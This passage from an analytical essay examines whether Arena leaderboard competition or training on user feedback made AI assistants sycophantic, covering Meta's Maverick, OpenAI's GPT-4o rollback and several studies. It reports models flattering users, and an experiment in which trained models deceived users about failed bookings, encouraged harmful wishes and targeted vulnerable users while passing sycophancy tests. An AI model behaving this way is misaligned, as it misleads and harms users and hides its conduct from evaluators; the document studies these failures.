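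The number of variants matters less than one might expect, because each additional one raises the expected maximum by a smaller amount.

| Variants tested | Best score above the average | Winner's extra flattery at a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.17 standard deviations |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't check whether the flattering ones scored higher. Luck in the votes would also weaken the effect. If luck accounted for half of the variation in measured scores, a correlation of 0.3 with the variants' true appeal would fall to about 0.21, and the winner's extra flattery to about 0.42 standard deviations. Collecting more votes on each variant before choosing would reduce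 the luck but make the company better at finding the variants that flatter.

Selection on this scale probably can't explain the Maverick case. A variant that was 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the other variants would not normally give more compliments than another version on over 90% of prompts. Zuckerberg's account of deliberate tuning fits that gap much better. Selection is more of a concern for products, because a company that released the winning variant would unintentionally pass the extra flattery on to users. It could also build its next variants from that winner and select again, adding a little more flattery each time.

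LMArena labels a score preliminary only if the developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and the label stays until the model receives 2,000 new votes after release. This corrects only for luck. A developer that tested exactly 10 variants would avoid the label and, in the example, still get about three-quarters of the extra flattery that comes from testing 27.

Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each company to perhaps three variants at a time. This would cut the extra flattery from 0.6 to 0.25 standard deviations, as long as the company didn't test another three soon afterward. They also want Arena to publish every private score. A company could still release its most flattering variant, but outsiders could see how many points it had gained by choosing that one.

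## GPT-4o, user feedback and the leaderboard at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI gave everyone who used ChatGPT an update to GPT-4o, a model it had launched in May 2024. Meta, by contrast, had kept its Arena tuning out of the Maverick that people could download. OpenAI later called the updated model "overly flattering or agreeable". It withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, and journalists have since interviewed many of the people involved. The role of OpenAI's own users is fairly clear, but Arena's is harder to establish, partly because much of the inside story comes from people the journalists don't name.

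### ChatGPT users as judges

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same request and asks which is better. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* story by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that an internal shift toward one-click feedback from users, rather than professionals' evaluations, helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. People involved in training told the reporters that OpenAI called the approach LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", and that ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day.

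Arena had collected about 3.5 million votes in its first two and a half years. Even if only one ChatGPT user in ten answered the question, OpenAI could have gathered that many choices within a few weeks. OpenAI therefore had little need for training data from Arena. If the leaderboard influenced GPT-4o, it was probably because OpenAI aimed for a high ranking or used Arena to test finished versions.

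According to the same story, pre-release versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals improved little on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning but did unexpectedly well on Arena. Although the Arena result is second-hand, it fits LMSYS's public table from August 2024, where ChatGPT-4o-latest held first place under every adjustment for length and formatting.

If a model wins more votes without reasoning better, its manner has probably become more appealing to users, possibly because it flatters them more. Users may also have rewarded answers that addressed their requests more directly, an improvement that a science test wouldn't detect.

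The reporters say that success with users led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One unnamed person who had worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as a "'wow' bump" but gave no figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* also reports that the company credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily use.

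### How the April update reached everyone

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that by the April 2025 update, the share of users who came back each day or week was an important measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalls hiring an audience measurement company in early 2023. Some colleagues objected because they saw no reason to care whether people used the product.

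For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some users. Four employees told the reporters that one version, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt wrong to the team. It tried too hard to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language.

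OpenAI has publicly confirmed much of this. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the update and the automated tests looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the employees' version makes it look more like OpenAI deliberately chose engagement over its testers' judgment when it launched the model.

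OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of unearned praise. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. OpenAI started restoring the previous version on Monday.

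OpenAI used user feedback twice in the update, first by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and then by using other users' reactions to help choose and approve the version it released. The second step works like choosing among private variants on Arena, except that the judges are customers. The most popular of five versions is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in popularity. If the correlation between popularity and flattery is again 0.3, that version would be about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than average.

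A single choice of that kind adds little flattery, but OpenAI released five major updates in GPT-4o's first year. If candidates' rates of flattery had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each round started from the previous winner, and OpenAI ignored flattery each time, five rounds would add about 17 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't treat each update as independent of the last.

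### Why a change of weight could tip the balance

OpenAI and the *Times* explain the failure slightly differently. In the *Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI, in its longer account, blames a combination of changes, including the thumbs reward, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

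A simple calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose that training combines two rewards, and let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to user feedback:

combined gap = (1 − w) × gap under the main reward + w × gap under user feedback

Suppose the main reward scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than plain ones, while user feedback scores them 0.5 higher. The combined gap is zero when *w* is 37.5%, so training reduces flattery below that point and increases it above. The table shows the results of hard training, with β at 5, for a model that starts at 40%. It assumes that all flattering answers earn the same reward, as do all plain ones.

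| Weight on user feedback | Combined reward gap | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.14 | 25% |
| 35% | −0.02 | 38% |
| 50% | +0.10 | 52% |

Suppose two changes to the training recipe each add 15 points to the weight on user feedback. With either change alone, the model flatters less than it did before training, but with both, flattery becomes the more common response. This example only illustrates OpenAI's explanation, because the company hasn't published its weights or reward gaps. It also hasn't said what its main reward consisted of. That reward could have included comparisons by hired raters, written rules or automatic checks, so the episode doesn't show that any particular one of these protects against flattery.

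OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs up records how an answer felt at the time. Someone who learns a month later that the cereal cafe was a bad idea is unlikely to go back and change the rating. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help with regrets of that kind, but would help less if people keep returning to an assistant because it flatters them.

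OpenAI does not mention Arena in either statement. This is only weak evidence that the leaderboard played no part, because a company apologising to its customers has little reason to add that it was also trying to improve its ranking. But OpenAI does list the checks a new version must pass, and none of them involves a public ranking. They are its own tests, safety evaluations, expert trials and A/B tests.

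### Flattery and attachment before April

The thumbs reward can't explain all of GPT-4o's flattery, since the model already flattered its users before the April update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman admitting that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the earlier of these as GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored in place of HH. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left users with a version that Altman had also criticised.

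Earlier use of head-to-head choices could account for the sycophancy in GG. In its first statement, OpenAI also describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches models to apply its principles, so user feedback may have had some influence before OpenAI added the extra reward. We can't tell from this how much each signal contributed to the March version.

People also became emotionally attached to these models years before Arena opened. Replika, which offered artificial companions, was using OpenAI's technology by 2020, and its head of AI at the time told the *Times* that many users fell in love with their companions. In 2024, people who tested ChatGPT's new voice told it "I'll miss you" when the trial ended. By March 2025, Altman and other executives were receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had.

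None of this measures whether attachment was rising. The closest thing to systematic evidence is a study that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in autumn 2024. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations contained more emotional content, but this may be because lonely people use ChatGPT more. The study also had no earlier period for comparison, so it doesn't show whether attachment was rising either.

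People can also become attached to an assistant that doesn't flatter them, perhaps because it listens patiently late at night. The early cases show that people could become attached to OpenAI's models before the April update, and Altman's admission shows that the sycophancy began at least one version before that update.

### Training on approval with no leaderboard

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't show what user feedback does alone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment without a leaderboard. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users, rating the assistant's answers and sometimes replying.

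In each round, the researchers collected conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained the assistant on them, and repeated this with the new version. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on individual answers marked good or bad. It suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because, unlike DPO, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The experiment covered 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

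| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with a therapist-like chatbot | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the wish and leave out its dangers |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not having to hear about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To play down the risks, so that more users took the action |
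| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In the political setting, the assistant was already quite sycophantic at the start, and training made it more so. The same general pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

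They next made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that most users would not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Average feedback from a large population therefore doesn't protect its most vulnerable members if the model can tell who they are.

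Under the idealised formula from Shapira and colleagues, training can increase flattery toward a small group of users while lowering the overall rate. If flattering answers earn 2 points more than plain ones from the vulnerable 2% of users, but half a point less from everyone else, then with a starting share of 40% and β at 1, training raises the share of flattering answers to 83% for the vulnerable users and lowers it to 29% for the others. The overall rate falls to about 30%, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that its model had improved.

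The researchers saw a related problem when they gave their models two of the sycophancy tests from Anthropic's 2023 study. Training on exploitable feedback often didn't change the scores, even when every simulated user gave such feedback. When only 2% did, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. A sycophancy test might still have detected HH's flattery, because HH flattered ordinary users openly. It would be less reliable for a model that flattered only people who seemed to want it.

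Common remedies were also unreliable. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, filtering made the assistant stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

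The experiment's weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers. It shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such approval, but not how many real people give it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup for risky actions was unrealistic, and they didn't run a trial with real users. They also didn't train a comparable model on ratings from hired workers or Arena visitors, so the experiment can't rank these sources of feedback.

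User feedback may be easier to exploit than hired raters' judgments. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. ChatGPT's memory gives the model information about the particular user that it could use to please them. OpenAI says that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. A model in an Arena battle has less information to exploit because it sees only the visitor's conversation.

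### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model. Surge AI's evaluators judged responses sycophantic to some degree in 9% of cases for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5, a fall of about 78%. OpenAI claims a reduction of more than two-thirds, according to *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* (Tom's Hardware). The two estimates are close, but Surge AI sells evaluation services and OpenAI was describing its own product.

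GPT-5's lower rate came with a cooler, more professional tone, whereas GPT-4o had written casually and used many emoji. Both models lost marks for offering solutions to people who only wanted to vent, but Surge AI's evaluators sometimes found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent. Some of the warmth that users missed may therefore have been appropriate, and their complaints aren't simply a demand for flattery.

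The backlash soon led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. A researcher at Syracuse University later analysed posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found clear emotional attachment in around 27% of them, according to The Decoder. OpenAI withdrew the model on 13 February 2026, citing declining traffic. The *Journal* reported that officials had also found GPT-4o's harmful effects difficult to contain.

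Users complained about too much flattery in April 2025 and too little warmth in August, though these may have been different people. Those who mocked the cereal cafe answer online were the most vocal, but an A/B test also includes people who like an answer and say nothing in public. A company could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether it followed complaints or return visits.

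GPT-5's rank on Arena at its launch can't show whether voters also missed the warmth, because a score combines tone with ability. A very positive tone is worth roughly 18 points, according to the earlier estimate from Arena's own coefficients. A new model that dropped that tone but gained 50 points through better answers would still rise by 32 points. A better test would compare the scores of two versions of GPT-5 that differ only in tone.

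In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users can now choose its personality, with options including "candid" and "friendly".

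OpenAI made its main model less sycophantic while Arena was still running, and the reported pressure to reverse course came from users and growth targets. This shows that competing on Arena didn't force the company to keep GPT-4o's manner, though the leaderboard may still have had some influence.

### The December 2025 memo

The clearest link between user signals and Arena at OpenAI comes from a memo Altman sent on 1 December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the memo, reports that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. The main threat was Google, whose new Gemini 3 model had beaten OpenAI's on several benchmarks.

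Bloomberg initially reported that Altman hadn't said exactly which fixes should come first. About a week later, Schechner and colleagues quoted his instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He also wanted OpenAI at the top of rankings such as Arena. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* connects the two and presents a more personable ChatGPT as Altman's way to a higher rank.

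That reading is plausible. If the earlier versions trained on user signals had done well on Arena, Altman had good reason to expect the same method to work again. But the short phrases that journalists quote don't prove that he saw training on user signals as a way to raise the model's Arena rank. He could have put both on the same list because he wanted user signals for growth and a high rank for publicity.

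The memo also came seven months after the rollback, so it can't explain how GPT-4o became flattering, but it is relevant to later models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in mid-December, about two weeks after the memo, and Fortune (2025) credited it with returning the company to the top of many benchmarks. Two weeks is a short time to retrain a model on new feedback and test it, so GPT-5.2 probably reflects decisions OpenAI made before the memo.

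Later evidence doesn't suggest that GPT-4o's worst behaviour has returned. Tom's Hardware reports that outside research found safety improvements in GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o, and that Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. But these evaluations concern people in distress, so a model could pass them and still overpraise a business plan or a poem.

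### Whether the leaderboard added anything

User feedback may have been enough to make GPT-4o flattering, even without Arena. Every step that OpenAI and its employees describe in the April update involved ChatGPT's own users, from the extra reward to the A/B test that outweighed the testers' doubts. But OpenAI was also competing on Arena at the time, so the leaderboard may also have had an influence. Williams and colleagues studied user feedback with no leaderboard involved, but their users were simulated. Each piece of evidence partly makes up for the other's weakness, and together they make it likely that user feedback alone can make a model flatter its users.

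Arena could still have encouraged OpenAI to continue with a method it had already chosen. Training on user signals had brought little improvement on the company's tests of science and reasoning, so engineers who wanted to continue needed other evidence of progress, which a high Arena rank would have provided. But they also had the jump in daily use, which mattered more to the business, and the reporters say the engineers continued because of the method's success with users. Showing that Arena made a difference would require a record of OpenAI giving user signals more weight because of an Arena result.

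The early success on Arena may instead have been a side effect of training the model to please ChatGPT's users. If Arena visitors like similar things, such a model will also rise on Arena. For example, if popularity in ChatGPT and on Arena had a correlation of 0.7 across versions, a version two standard deviations above average in ChatGPT would be expected to score 1.4 standard deviations above average on Arena. A side effect would explain why the strong result reportedly surprised people at OpenAI, since a team that had tuned the model for Arena would have expected it.

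The judgments of ChatGPT users and Arena voters probably overlap only partly, since users may return to ChatGPT for companionship that Arena voters never experience. OpenAI could measure the overlap by comparing its private variants' Arena scores with their A/B test results, but it has published no such comparison.

Even if Arena had closed in 2024, the April update would probably have reached users in much the same form, because OpenAI would still have had millions of daily comparisons, a thumbs button under every answer and managers who tracked how often users returned. This is less clear for models that OpenAI trained after December 2025, by which time its chief executive had made a high rank an explicit goal.

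## Comparing companies that care more and less about the leaderboard

OpenAI was training on user feedback and competing for rank at the same time, so its history can't show how much each contributed to its models' flattery. Other companies have put varying amounts of effort into their Arena rank. If leaderboard pressure makes assistants flatter their users, the companies that most want a high rank should have the most flattering assistants. Testing this requires measuring how much each company cares about Arena and how much its models flatter users, and both are hard to measure.

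### How much each company wants a high rank

Companies don't publish how much their rank matters to them, so outsiders infer it from the companies' behavior. Three signs are fairly easy to check: how many private variants a company tests, how often its launch posts cite its rank, and whether it enters a special version it doesn't release.

The number of private variants a company tests is probably the best of these measures, because testing them takes effort and the company commits to it before it knows the results. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found the most variants at Meta, followed by Google and Amazon. They also name OpenAI, but not xAI or Anthropic, among the companies that benefited most from private testing. However, their count covers only three months, and Meta was about to release Llama 4. A company with no launch coming up could have tested few variants in those months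 even if it cared about the leaderboard.

The rapid changes in first place are indirect evidence of the same practice. An experimental Gemini model reached the top on 14 November 2024, a new ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and a second experimental Gemini model retook first place a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could hardly have developed a new model in a week, so it must have been testing several at once.

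Launch posts are weaker evidence because companies usually mention their rank only when it is good. The causation could also run the other way. If a model happens to flatter and voters like the flattery, the company has a high rank to advertise even if it never aimed for one.

Entering a special version of a model is the clearest sign that a company cares about the leaderboard, but also the rarest. The one well-documented case is Meta's Arena entry for Maverick. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes its answer to a request for a riddle as "full of flattery".

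A company's share of Arena's traffic may be a poor measure of how much it cares about the leaderboard, even though Singh and colleagues report that share for more companies. Arena decides how often visitors see each model, so a large share may reflect Arena's choices more than the company's. Meta had the smallest share of the four companies for which the table gives a figure, although it had by far the most private variants.

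| Company | Evidence of interest in Arena | Largest share of one day's battles for a single model, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 private variants in one month and a special version tuned for votes | 17.9% |
| Google | 10 private variants, and two experimental models that took first place a week apart | 34% |
| OpenAI | Named among the main beneficiaries of private testing; a top rank was an explicit goal by December 2025 | 34% |
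| xAI | Grok-3 reached first place in March 2025, on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 22.0% |
| Anthropic | Little direct evidence of effort, though its models have ranked very high | |

Meta and Google clearly cared about Arena in early 2025, and OpenAI did by the end of that year. There is too little evidence to rank xAI and Anthropic. In the first week of July 2026, Anthropic's models held the top five places on Arena's text leaderboard, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026). That doesn't show how much Anthropic cared about Arena, because a company can reach the top by building a better model.

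### Eleven assistants that took the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of companies' models, measures social sycophancy. It covers 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but none from xAI. All 11 affirmed users more than people did, by about 50% on average (49% in the version *Science* published in March 2026).

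The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The human answers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The models' average was 47% higher. The paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human figure, so "47% higher" probably means 47 percentage points, which would put the models at about 86%.

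For the second set, the researchers picked 2,000 Reddit posts on which the top-voted reply said the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure is 0% only because of how the posts were picked. Other readers might have sided with some of the posters, so the 51% somewhat overstates how far the models depart from ordinary human judgment. The third set had more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception and self-harm. The models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear position.

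A habit found in all 11 models, from seven developers, probably has a shared cause. One of the models was a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, which had little chance of ranking near the top of Arena. Leaderboard pressure could still explain why some models affirm users more than others, but the study is not well suited to measuring those differences.

One problem is how the researchers calculated the rate for the first and third sets:

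endorsement rate = endorsements / (endorsements + objections)

The researchers left out answers that took no explicit position, because their human checks had found the labels for such answers unreliable. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice answers. If one model endorsed 400 users and objected to 100, its rate would be 80%. A model that endorsed 600 and objected to 400 would have a rate of 60%, although it endorsed more users. The researchers checked that models still endorsed users more often than humans did when all the answers were counted, but the order of the companies could change.

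The choice of models is another problem. The only Google model tested was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, while OpenAI's two included GPT-5, released in August 2025. Any difference between the companies could therefore come from the models' size or age.

### Why users reward it

The same paper reports experiments on whether people like being affirmed. In one, 804 participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read an answer that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. In the *Science* version, the total rises to 2,405 participants.

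In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. The sycophantic answers also made them more certain that they had been right, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

The study didn't involve a leaderboard, so any company that follows its users' ratings or return visits has a reason to let its assistant keep flattering them. How much users prefer flattery is less certain. In the live experiment, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. This compared approval with condemnation, so participants might have liked a balanced assistant just as much as the approving one.

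In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the tone, making half the answers sound like a close friend and half like a machine. The machine-like tone did not weaken the effect of sycophancy on how right participants felt or on their willingness to make amends. Sycophancy increased their willingness to return more when the answers were machine-like, but that difference was barely significant.

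This result complicates any ranking of companies by how warm their assistants sound. A company could build an assistant with a cool, professional manner that still tells users they were right to lie to a friend. That assistant would do well on a test of compliments but badly on the test Cheng and colleagues used.

### Rankings that disagree

In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rated Google's Gemini 4 Argon the most flattering model on AA-PersonalityBench, a newer test that looks at personality directly. xAI's Grok 4.7 received a low rating for flattery. Google's result fits the leaderboard explanation, because the company had tested many variants. It fits the user-feedback explanation equally well, because Google also has one of the largest consumer audiences.

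The result for xAI is harder to interpret because there is no measure of how much the company cared about its Arena rank in 2026. Grok-3 had reached first place in 2025, and it was one of the models that fell when Arena adjusted for tone, length and formatting. A low rating for Grok 4.7 counts against the leaderboard explanation if xAI still cared as much about its rank in 2026, but supports it if xAI had lost interest by then.

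Google's ranking also depends on the test. *ELEPHANT*, which defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving a user's "face", or desired self-image, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. It tested an older Gemini, so Google's models may have become more flattering since. But the two tests measure different things, so no one can tell how much of the difference in ranking is due to the model rather than the test.

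This disagreement is common. *syco-bench* gives each model four tests, one of which measures how far the model plays along with delusional statements. Scores differ substantially between models within each test but are only weakly related across the four tests. A company could therefore look flattering or restrained depending on which test a researcher chose.

Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic describes using an automatic classifier on conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It assessed whether Claude's praise was proportionate to the merit of the user's ideas, so the figures cover flattery as well as agreement.

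Surge AI's evaluators also arrived at 9%, for GPT-4o, but this doesn't mean that Claude in 2026 was equally sycophantic. Surge AI's people graded responses, while Anthropic's software graded whole conversations, which offer more opportunities to flatter. The two also used different prompts and definitions.

Companies also choose which comparisons to publish. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon compares the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others. The blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google picked whichever older model made Argon look better, most clearly in the sycophancy comparison. Even if the individual scores are accurate, readers can't use such a report to judge whether Google's models are becoming more or less sycophantic.

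### What else differs between companies

Even if someone solved the measurement problems and found that the companies that care most about Arena had the most flattering assistants, the leaderboard might not be the cause, because those companies differ from the rest in many other ways.

Their customers ask for different things. Anthropic's figures show how much this could matter. Imagine two assistants that behave identically, with sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 6% of all others. If relationships make up 10% of the first company's conversations and 40% of the second's, the overall rates are

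0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 6% = 7.9%

0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 6% = 13.6%

One assistant can look far more sycophantic than another only because their users talk about different things. Companies with large consumer audiences may also have more reason to advertise a high Arena rank, so rank-seeking and flattery would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Giving every model the same prompts removes the difference in topics, but not the effect of having trained on feedback from different customers.

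Companies also write different rules for how their assistants should behave. Triantoro (2026) notes in *AIs have ‘personalities’* that Anthropic gives Claude principles that steer it toward careful, measured answers, while xAI instructs Grok to be irreverent. An irreverent assistant may give few compliments even if xAI badly wants to win votes. Triantoro adds that different companies' raters reward different qualities, so ordinary preference training can also produce different personalities.

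Some of these rules are in an assistant's hidden instructions, which a tester can remove. *syco-bench* runs its tests both with and without the instructions that each provider uses on its website. If a model flatters only with the instructions, the flattery didn't come from training on votes. If it also flatters without them, the cause is somewhere in its training, and all four candidates remain possible.

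The effect of deliberate work against sycophancy is harder to separate from the effect of the leaderboard. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, while OpenAI's release process still had none in April 2025. A company that has measured sycophancy for years may have reduced it regardless of how much it cares about Arena. If companies that worry about flattery also tend to distrust leaderboards, the comparison will make Arena look more harmful than it is.

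The choice of grader can also bias the comparison toward one company. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether answers endorsed the user, although GPT-4o was one of the models they were testing. Human checks showed that it reliably distinguished endorsements from objections, but they don't rule out a small bias toward OpenAI's style, which could be enough to reverse the order of two companies with similar scores. Using graders from several companies would show which rankings stay the same whichever grader is used.

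### Too few companies for a reliable correlation

The number of companies is a more basic limit. A natural test would order them by interest in Arena and again by flattery, then calculate the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Let *d* be the difference between a company's places in the two orders, and *n* the number of companies:

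rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Adding Amazon to the five companies in the table makes *n* 6, and the formula simplifies to 1 − (Σd²/35). If the orders match except that two separate pairs of neighbours are swapped, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is about 0.89.

Six companies can be ordered in 720 ways. If flattery were unrelated to interest in Arena, each order would be equally likely, and 24 of them, or 3.3%, would give a correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction. That is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. The next lower possible value, 0.83, is not significant, because 42 orders, or 5.8%, give a correlation at least that strong in either direction. A third pair of swapped neighbours would therefore make the result insignificant.

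| Number of companies | Rank correlation needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

With only the five companies in the table, the correlation would have to be perfect to be statistically significant. A researcher who expected a positive correlation from the start could use a one-sided test, which lowers the required correlation for six companies to 0.83, but that is still very strong.

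Real relationships between company policy and model behaviour are unlikely to be that strong. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of six companies would reach significance less than one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 30 companies, more than compete seriously for the top of Arena.

Poor measurement makes this worse. As a rough rule,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

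where a reliability of 1 means a measure without random error. If both measures had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.48. The weak relationships among the tests in *syco-bench* suggest that any single test may be a poor guide to flattery in general.

Testing more models doesn't help much. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested include three from Meta, which probably share training data, raters and written rules. Counting them as three independent cases would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

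A researcher could also find a correlation by luck after trying enough combinations. Three measures of interest in Arena and four tests of sycophancy give 12 correlations. If each had a 3.3% chance of passing by luck and all were independent, at least one would pass about a third of the time. In practice the correlations would overlap, so the risk is somewhat lower, but a researcher should still choose the measures before looking at the results.

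A correlation across companies, whether weak or strong, would therefore be little evidence about whether leaderboards matter.

### Following one company over time

Comparing successive models from one company is more promising. Its customers, raters and written rules usually change more slowly than its models, so they matter less when one compares a version with the version before it. A change that affects the whole industry could still mislead, but a second company can help to correct for it:

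effect of greater interest in Arena = (change in flattery at company A) − (change at company B)

Suppose company A starts working harder for its leaderboard rank between two versions of its model, while company B's interest in its rank stays the same. If flattery rises from 20% to 32% at A and from 15% to 22% at B, the estimated effect of A's extra effort is 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points. This assumes that A's flattery would otherwise have risen by the same 7 points as B's. Data from several earlier versions of each model would help check this assumption.

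Every version would need the same prompts and the same grader. Companies withdraw old models, so someone has to save their answers while the models are available. Findeis and colleagues have released open-source software for measuring personality traits, which would make it easier to measure versions from different years the same way.

This design fails when a company changes two things at once. For example, a rise in flattery after Altman's December 2025 memo could have come from the push for user signals or the push for leaderboard rank.

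The most informative cases are companies whose models became less flattering without losing rank. OpenAI is a partial example. GPT-5 flattered less than GPT-4o, and in July 2026 a successor, GPT-5.5, had an Arena score of 1481, 28 points behind the leader. By the Arena formula, it would be expected to win about 46% of votes against the top model. OpenAI therefore stayed competitive after adopting a less flattering style. But Surge AI measured the drop in flattery between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which does not show that GPT-5.5 flatters as little as GPT-5.

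Anthropic may be a better example, but its record also has gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in sixth place in August 2024, before Arena made style control its default scoring method, and by July 2026 Claude models held the top five places. The scoring change may explain part of the climb, since style control had already moved Anthropic's models up when Arena first tried it. There is also no matching 2024 figure for Anthropic's 9%, so it isn't clear whether Claude became less sycophantic during the climb.

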